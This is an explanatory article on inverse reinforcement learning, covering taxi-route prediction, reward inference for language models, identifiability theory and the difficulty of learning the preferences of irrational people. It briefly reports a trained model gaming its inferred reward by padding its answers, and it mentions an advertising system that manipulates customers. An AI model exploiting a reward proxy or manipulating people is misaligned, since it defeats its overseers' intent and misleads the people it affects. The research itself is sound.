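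The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm can't list them all. Instead, it works backwards from the destination to find how much probability lies beyond each junction, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver would use each road.

### 100,000 miles of taxi driving

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They learned a single set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

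| Method | Average distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action probabilities | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-margin method looks for weights that score the drivers' routes well above all others. It did worse than both probabilistic methods, as one would expect if drivers don't always choose well. The better probabilistic method beat the action-by-action formula by a small but statistically significant amount, and the gap shrank to about 1 percentage point when the researchers used that formula's learned weights to find the best route directly. Most of the gain over the fastest-route prediction came simply from learning what drivers care about.

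The test measured the model's predictions because nobody knows the drivers' true reward. The predictions are also useful in themselves. The model can infer where a driver is going from the first part of a trip, because a driver heading west is taking a poor route to anywhere in the east. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also uses the taxi data to predict the driver's choice at the next intersection.

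### Inferring rewards from written answers

Language models learn from demonstrations through *supervised fine-tuning*, a form of behavioural cloning that trains them to reproduce example answers word for word. IRL could extract a reward from the same examples, but the maximum-entropy formula needs a sum over every possible path, which here means every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Current methods estimate the sum from answers that the model writes, and alternate between updating the reward and updating the model.

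Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward simple enough for a person to inspect. They described each answer by eight features, including its length, topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it was. They then trained a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers using these features, their squares and their products. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. As the model improved, they kept retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers.

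Despite the title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not people. It wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and had another language model compare its answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the judging model preferred the trained model's answers, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
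|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The inferred reward worked best as a second stage after copying when there were many demonstrations, and it did better than copying alone when there were few. Wiliński and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization as a second stage, which trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward. Here they trained the model to favour the demonstrations over its own answers. This reached 82.0%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two second-stage results overlap.

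The results were weaker on a second model, Gemma 3-4B. Copying followed by training with the inferred reward won 61.8% of comparisons, up from 50.1% with copying alone. But copying followed by rewarding high ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, two of the inputs to the inferred reward, won 75.9%. All these figures rely on a single judge, and they don't account for how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

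An inferred reward is still a proxy, and a model can exploit it. When the researchers stopped updating the classifier, longer answers earned more reward, and the Qwen model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Its win rate was only 58.1%. The cause was visible in the classifier's weights, which were large and positive for length. With regular updates, answers averaged about 648 tokens.

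In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to maths and programming, where checkers already supply a reward for the final answer. They wanted a *process reward*, which scores the steps leading to that answer. Their demonstrations were solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four for each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 programming problems. They used these to train a network that assigns a reward to every token. They then trained the language model on a combination of this reward and the checker's, weighted mostly towards the checker's.

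The main baseline used RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, with only the checker's reward. The table gives average scores on five maths tests and two programming tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Copying only | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Checker's reward only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
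| Checker's and inferred rewards | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Copying made both models worse, while the inferred reward raised scores by 1.8 to 4.3 points over the checker alone. The smaller model's gain in maths is 2.8 points in the paper's text but 1.8 in its table. Most of that gain comes from one of the five maths tests, the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. The smaller model's score there rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, or from one problem to three. Its average gain on the other four tests was 0.5 points. The programming gains are larger but come mostly from one of the two tests.

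Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable, so Wu and colleagues counted the model's own correct answers as extra demonstrations and used only its failed attempts as the contrast. The checker decided which answers were correct, so the inferred reward draws partly on the checker's judgments as well as on Claude's solutions.

A process reward can help most when the checker's reward is sparse. On problems that the starting model couldn't solve, training with the checker's reward made little progress for a long time, while training with the inferred reward produced improvements early and led to higher accuracy. Wu and colleagues also froze the inferred reward and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on another collection of maths problems, without a checker. The new model did about as well as one trained with the checker's reward, which supports Ng and Russell's claim that rewards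 transfer, at least from one set of maths problems to another.

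## How much of the reward can behaviour reveal?

Even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct behavioural model, an observer could not fully determine the reward. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any optimal demonstrator, because every behaviour is optimal under it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the behaviour of an optimal controller reveals the costs it minimises.

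The zero reward is easy to exclude. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, an action they never take must be worse than the ones they do take. Under a reward of 0 everywhere, all actions are optimal, so the demonstrator in the corridor would sometimes walk left. A noisy demonstrator also excludes the zero reward, because that reward would make all actions equally likely.

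Other rewards are harder to rule out. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a right prize of 3, always walking right is consistent with any left prize below 2.43, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether the left prize is 1 or 2.3. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they would only repeat the same walk. A reward is *partially identifiable* if the data only narrow it down to a set of alternatives that more data of the same kind can't separate.

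### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large this set is for different kinds of data. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that a reward $R$ would produce. Two rewards belong to the same group if they produce the same data, and a learning method can end up with any member of the true reward's group. Now let $g(R)$ be whatever the user wants to calculate from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if

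$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

that is, if every reward in a group gives the same answer.

Left prizes of 1 and 2.3 give the same best policy, so the difference between them doesn't matter if the goal is only to make a robot walk the same corridor, but it does if the goal is to learn how much the demonstrator likes the left exit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction. A method meant to imitate a person doesn't have to find their true preferences as long as the imitation is good, but a method meant to discover what the person wants does.

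### Changes that the data can't detect

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another. The simplest is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling both prizes in the corridor doesn't change which exit is better. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, because its additions cancel along every route.

*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a commuter's bus takes the ring road on half of days and drives through town on the rest. A reward of 2 for either route averages 2, and so does a reward of 10 for the ring road and −6 for the town. The commuter decides only whether to board, so both versions lead to the same decisions. Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a step that can't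 happen, such as jumping from cell 1 to cell 4.

The widest class, *optimality-preserving changes*, keeps the best actions in every state the same but can alter almost everything else. To construct one, choose any number $\Psi(s)$ as the new value of each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then choose new rewards $R'$ so that, on average over the next state $s'$,

$$E[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s),$$

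with equality for the best actions and only for them. In the corridor, let $\Psi$ be 5 in cells 1, 2 and 3. The steps to the right must then have rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The left exit can have any reward below 5, such as 4.9 or −100, and the other steps to the left can have any reward below 0.5. Walking right is still best in every cell, although the new rewards look nothing like the original ones.

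The table shows which of these changes remain possible after unlimited data of each kind, assuming the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and, for noisy choices, the coefficient $\beta$. The maximum-entropy demonstrator here is a version that can handle chance, and it maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

| Data | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution over next states | Other optimality-preserving changes |
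|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum-entropy policy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | No | Only with equal potentials at all starting states | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of trajectories | No | No | No | No |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of trajectories | Yes | No | No | No |

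No kind of data in the table determines the reward for steps that can't happen. Data on whole trajectories also don't determine the reward for steps that can't be reached from any starting state. In some environments, error-free comparisons also don't rule out certain changes to the reward function that keep all rewards in the same order.

Potential shaping lowers the return of a whole trajectory by the potential of its starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every return falls by the same amount, so comparisons between whole trajectories don't change. A partial trajectory can end in any state, and its return also depends on the potential of that state, so comparing partial trajectories reveals the shaping.

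### What mistakes reveal

The table also shows that a demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who doesn't. An optimal demonstrator always goes right, whether the left prize is 1 or 2.3. If we treat the walk as a single choice between the two direct routes, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ goes right 81% of the time when the left prize is 1, but 53% of the time when it is 2.3.

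Comparisons work the same way. A judge who never errs always prefers a return of 3 to a return of 2 or 0. A Boltzmann-rational judge with $\beta = 1$ prefers 3 to 2 in 73% of cases and 3 to 0 in 95%, so the error rate shows how far apart the returns are. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula and the observer knows $\beta$. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, points out that a change in the scale of the rewards can be invisible if the scale of the noise changes with it. Doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability the same.

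For an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator, every reward in the group has the same best policies, as long as the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons don't guarantee this, because they reveal only an order, not how much better one option is than another. Suppose an agent can take a small prize for sure or a gamble with an even chance of a big prize or nothing. If the small prize is worth 2 and the big prize 3, the small prize is better, because the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. If the small prize is worth only 1, the gamble is better. In both cases, the judge ranks the big prize first, the small prize second and nothing last.

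Reward functions that share the same best policy can still rank the other policies differently, in which case they can't all pass the stricter test of ranking every policy correctly. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin at every step gets an average return of 1.18 if the left prize is 1, which is better than always going left. If the left prize is 2.3, the coin-tossing agent gets 2.05, which is worse than always going left.

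### A new environment

Adding one cell to the right side of the corridor moves the right exit to cell 5. Reaching it from cell 1 takes four steps, so the prize of 3 is worth $0.9^3 \times 3 = 2.19$. The agent should still go right if the left prize is 1, but should go left if it is 2.3. The original demonstrations fit both rewards, so they don't show which way the agent should go.

Noisy demonstrators don't solve this problem, because reward can still be redistributed over next states. If the bus company closes the ring-road route, every bus goes through town. One reward for the commuter then gives boarding an average of 2, and the other gives it −6. A third could give it any number $x$, by assigning $x$ to the town and $4 - x$ to the ring road. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's transition probabilities have changed, the observer can choose any average reward for that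 action and find a reward in the group that gives it.

This result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, but potential shaping can still cause problems in a new environment. The designer has to average the shaping term over the next states using the old environment's probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel in an environment with different probabilities. Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is a transferable definition of the task is true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but an inferred reward that fits all the demonstrations may not transfer.

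### Observing more than one situation

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what is missing for a maximum-entropy demonstrator whose rewards depend on the state and action. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the observed probability of each action and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of each next state. For *any* choice of state values $v$, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy and those values:

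$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The terms with $v$ are potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Researchers often add a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward from the group, but they can't tell from the rule whether that reward is the demonstrator's own.

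The missing information is how the demonstrator weighs immediate reward against future reward, and a second demonstrator with a different discount factor can supply it. Take the single choice between the two direct routes again, with $\beta = 1$, a left prize $L$ and a right prize $R$. The logarithm of the odds of going right is $\gamma^2 R - L$. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 goes right 81% of the time, so

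$$0.81R - L = 1.43.$$

Prizes of $R = 3$ and $L = 1$ satisfy this equation, but so do $R = 4$ and $L = 1.81$. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 goes right 44% of the time, so $0.25R - L = -0.25$. Subtracting this from the first equation gives $0.56R = 1.68$, so the right prize is 3 and the left prize is 1.

This example recovers the exact numbers because it assumes that all other steps have a reward of 0. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that a maximum-entropy demonstrator's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. The constant is harmless in their setting, where the interaction never ends. But in the corridor, adding 1 to the reward for every step would make pacing back and forth forever worth 10, and walking to the right exit worth only 5.14.

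In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities and discount factors. Two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant if and only if they pass this test. Different discount factors alone are enough only if the actions differ enough in their effects. No number of demonstrators is enough if the state includes something they can't influence. For example, a person's actions can't show how much they love sunshine if nothing they do affects the weather. This gap doesn't matter for planning as long as the new agent can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition under which a reward that fits two demonstrators also produces the best policy in a third environment,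 even if the reward isn't fully identified.

These results assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's exact policy, but real data only provide estimates. Suppose the second observation comes from the corridor with one extra cell instead of from a less patient demonstrator. The equation for the right prize becomes $0.081R = 0.243$, which has the same solution. But the two corridors are too similar to give a reliable answer, since an error of 0.05 on the right-hand side now shifts the estimated prize by 0.62, compared with 0.09 when the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.5.

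*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a case in which this goes badly wrong. The true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The demonstrators' actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. This pair of environments passes the test, but because the demonstrators had so little influence over the state, their behaviour is also nearly optimal for the *negative* of the true reward. In a third environment, the agent always moves from the unrewarded state to the rewarded one, where it can choose to stay or leave. An agent trained on the negative reward tends to leave, which lowers its return by about 4.81, where a reward of 1 at every step would give a return of 10.

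Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. If two environments differ enough and the inferred reward fits both demonstrators closely enough, the reward transfers approximately to any other environment. With a single demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes to the original environment.

### When the demonstrator discounts differently

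So far, each demonstrator has multiplied rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay. Behavioural scientists find that people's behaviour fits *hyperbolic* discounting better, which in its simplest form divides a reward after $t$ steps by $1 + t$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person should join. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. The person therefore never exercises, and joins only if they don't foresee this change in preference.

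Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour like this generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under ordinary discounting, even if the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator discounts. The corridor again shows why. A hyperbolic demonstrator divides the right prize by 3, so with $\beta = 1$ the log-odds of going right are $R/3 - L$. They equal −1 both when $R = 3$ and $L = 2$ and when $R = 1$ and $L = 1.33$, so the demonstrator goes right 27% of the time in either case. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should go right in the first case, where the discounted right prize is 2.43 and the left prize is 2, and left in the second, where they are 0.81 and 1.33.

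The theorem covers almost any mismatch between the demonstrator's discounting and the agent's, including when each uses a different constant discount factor. This also explains why a second demonstrator with a different discount factor gave Cao and colleagues useful information that the first demonstrator's behaviour did not contain.

### Choosing without knowing the reward

A designer who cannot get more data must still choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

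In the corridor with the extra cell, suppose the designer knows that the right prize is 3 and the left prize is between 0 and 2.43. Going right is worth 2.19, so it can lose at most 0.24 compared with the best route, if the left prize is 2.43. Going left can lose 2.19, if the left prize is 0. Going right is therefore much safer, although the designer still doesn't know which route is best. A policy that goes left one time in ten does slightly better, with a worst loss of 0.22. A method that happened to pick a left prize of 2.3 would send the agent left and risk losing 2.19, ten times as much.

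The calculation also shows how large a loss the ambiguity could cause, whereas the framework of groups only classifies ambiguity as harmless or not. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those the designer considers, so a wrong behavioural model can invalidate it. The approach can also be too cautious, because it gives an implausible reward as much influence as a likely one. A designer with a trustworthy prior could minimise the average loss instead.

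Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses the narrower question of how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. They tested it by simulating a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it, and a person, Alice, who valued these objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. The algorithm received one demonstration and five comparisons. Under the rewards that fit this evidence, her preference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the evidence didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

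## What happens when the people observed are not rational?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student acts rationally has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. A more likely explanation is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The Boltzmann formula allows for random mistakes, but the observer can't use it to work out which way the student went wrong. The student might have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

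If the observer has to work out the behavioural model as well as the reward, the same behaviour has to reveal two unknowns.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases. A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi = p(R)$, and the observer sees only $\pi$.

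Any reward fits any behaviour $\pi$ under some planner, namely one that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives.

A less strange planner can also reverse a conclusion. In the corridor, hypothesis A assigns a reward of 3 to the right exit and 1 to the left, and hypothesis B swaps them. One trip to the right raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.89, using a coefficient $\beta$ of 1, which describes a demonstrator who favours better routes. A coefficient of −1 describes one who favours worse routes to the same degree. The probability of going right is then 0.193 under A and 0.899 under B, so the same trip lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.193 / (0.193 + 0.899) = 0.18.

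Observing more trips wouldn't show which coefficient is correct, because hypothesis A with a coefficient of 1 and hypothesis B with a coefficient of −0.65 both predict that the demonstrator goes right on 81% of trips.

The table gives five explanations for a demonstrator who always walks right.

| Planner | Reward | What the demonstrator would want |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead and picks the best route | 1 for the left exit, 3 for the right | To reach the right exit |
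| Goes right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left | To step right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step right, 0 for each step left | To avoid stepping right |
| Plans ahead and picks the worst route | −1 for the left exit, −3 for the right | To avoid the right exit above all |

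The three middle explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate*, fit any behaviour. They are a planner that ignores the reward, a greedy planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person did, and that greedy planner and reward with both negated. The bottom row negates the planner and the reward of the top row. An assistant that believed this explanation would try to keep the demonstrator away from the exit they are walking towards.

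Observing a rational demonstrator in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity about the reward. It doesn't help when the demonstrator may be irrational, because a person who reliably picks the worst route in one environment can do the same in the next.

The same confusion can arise in ordinary commercial systems. An advertising system might show a customer a manipulative advert, record the purchase that follows, and infer that the customer likes the product. To avoid this mistake, the system would need a planner that accounts for the advert's influence.

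### Losing half of the worst case

An agent that knows nothing about the reward can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that they credit to Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

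To see why, let $M$ be the largest possible regret, and let $R$ be a reward under which some policy has regret $M$. The best and worst returns under $R$ differ by $M$. Negating the reward swaps the best and worst policies. So the regret of $\pi$ under $R$ is the gap between its return and the best return, and its regret under $-R$ is the gap between its return under $R$ and the worst return under $R$. The two gaps add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more.

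Suppose the prizes in the corridor can be anything from −1 to 1, and the agent chooses only between the two direct routes. Going right loses 1.81 if the left prize is 1 and the right prize is −1. Going left loses 1.81 if the prizes are swapped. An agent that tosses a coin loses 0.905 on average in both cases, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward as the "ought". The comparison is loose, since what a person wants is arguably also a fact about that person. The theorem covers only what can be inferred from behaviour, so other facts, such as how someone's brain reaches a decision, might still help identify the reward.

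### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, fails to rule out a planner that always picks the worst route. Scientists usually use this preference to reject such far-fetched explanations, and it allows many other kinds of inference despite similar impossibility results, called *no free lunch* theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

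No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains, because a program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, in order to output the policy. The degenerate explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. A program for the greedy one, for example, needs only the policy, a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The degenerate explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

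This proof requires a programming language in which these conversions add at most $c$ to the length of a program, for some small $c$. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the true explanation and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, although the conversions take only a few lines in ordinary languages.

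Under the same condition, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that negating both the planner and the reward changes the complexity by at most $c$. Even a small difference can matter, because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the proof doesn't establish that the negated explanation is longer.

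Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They give two arguments for the conjecture but no proof. First, a true account of someone's planner would have to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment on *anchoring*, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Second, philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to separate people's goals from their mistakes. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation is also among the simplest, but the degenerate ones still compete with it.

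Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes those three, but an explanation could still use one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

### When the model is only slightly wrong

A practical question is how much damage a nearly correct behavioural model can do. Skalse and Abate answered it in 2024 for the three standard models: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy. They assumed unlimited data and asked which errors in the model still let the observer infer a reward equivalent to the true one.

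The Boltzmann model is fairly tolerant if the aim is only to find the best policies. It succeeds if and only if the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Suppose the true prizes are 3 and 1, but the demonstrator goes right 60% of the time instead of the 81% that the formula predicts. The observer infers that the right route is better by 0.41 instead of 1.43, but still identifies the correct exit.

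If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only an error in $\beta$, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only an error in how much the demonstrator values randomness. The optimality model tolerates no error under either test.

Assuming the wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5, so they go right only 44% of the time, and the observer assumes a factor of 0.9. The observer concludes that the left route is better. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that acts on this conclusion gets a discounted reward of 1 instead of 2.43.

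Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor can have a large effect, in any environment where actions make a difference. On a scale where the distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1, no method based on these models can guarantee an error below 0.5. This is because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to calculate it. Suppose the true factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. To the observer, a reward with a potential of 1,000 in cell 2 fits the demonstrations as well as one without it. At a factor of 0.89, the step into cell 2 adds 890 and the step out subtracts 1,000, which is discounted to 890. At 0.9, the step out is discounted to 900 instead, so going right earns 10 less than it would without the potential, and the agent goes left.

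They proved the same for errors about how the environment works. Suppose the observer thinks the commuter's bus takes the ring road on 50% of days, but it actually does so on 49%. If the reward is 1,000 when the bus takes the ring road and −996 when it goes through the town, the average reward is 2 under the observer's belief and −17.96 in reality.

These are worst cases, and both examples need enormous rewards. If the observer assumes that only the exits have rewards and that the left prize is 1, then mistaking 0.9 for 0.89 changes the estimate of the right prize from 3 to 3.07. The theorems show that a nearly correct model doesn't by itself guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward. The observer also needs a reason to exclude extreme rewards.

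Skalse and Abate found a similar weakness when the observer's record of the behaviour is slightly inaccurate. A demonstrator who barely cares about the outcome might go right on 50.25% of trips, and one with the opposite reward on 49.75%, so a small error in the record can reverse the inferred reward. They acknowledge that this proof relies on rewards close to zero, which are unlikely in practice and which a researcher could exclude.

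### Short sight and locked doors

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong model of people's behaviour harms reward inference. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and gave them biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. An observer who treated them as Boltzmann-rational could end up with worse beliefs about their reward than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior.

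In the corridor, suppose hypothesis A is true, but the demonstrator looks only one step ahead. From cell 1 they can see only the left exit, so they go left. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of 1 lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.18 after one trip and to 0.01 after three. An observer who knew how far the demonstrator looks ahead would keep the probability at 0.5, because such a demonstrator goes left under both hypotheses.

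A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues used four possible rewards, so identifying the right one would take 1.386 units of information (the natural logarithm of 4). Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under every reward, and their behaviour supplied only 0.004 units. Drivers who planned three steps ahead supplied 0.696, about half the total, because only those who cared strongly about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

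An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems but doesn't contradict them, because the theorems concern the worst reward that fits the behavior, while the simulations average over a limited set of rewards. The observer still needs a precise model of a bias to exploit it and learn more than a rational person would reveal.

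The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that this error can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, suppose the left exit is locked and the demonstrator knows it. The demonstrator goes right whatever they prefer, so their trips contain no evidence about the prizes. An observer who thinks both exits are open raises the probability of A to 0.89 after one trip and to 0.998 after three.

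### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how the demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. They trained a neural network to predict what the demonstrator will do, given a map and a reward. Once the network has learned to plan like the demonstrator, they can search for the reward that makes its predictions match new behaviour.

An observer can't infer both how the demonstrator plans and what the rewards are without further assumptions, so the method makes two. The first is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The second is that the observer either knows the reward in some tasks or can assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the version with known rewards, the network learned the demonstrator's way of planning from 7,000 tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, the network first learned to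 imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

They tested both versions on grid worlds with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six were the basic kinds: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and two types of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The naive discounter doesn't foresee its own changes of mind. The methods in the first two columns use the same kind of network, trained to imitate a fixed model.

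| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, starting near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But assuming optimality worked almost as well for the naive discounter as for the optimal demonstrator, and failed mainly when the demonstrator was noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square reveals that square's location, which is nearly all an agent needs to know in these grid worlds.

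Without the initial training on an optimal planner, the average fell to 2.6%. One would expect this from the impossibility result, because nothing then favours a reward over its negative.

Using the network also lowered performance. An exact planning algorithm used in its place reached 98.1% when the demonstrator was optimal, about ten points more than either learned version. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks available in 2019.

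### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferences can still be inferred, but only with *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. One example is Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal. It rules out the person who always picks the worst route, but it is least reliable for difficult tasks, where people most need help.

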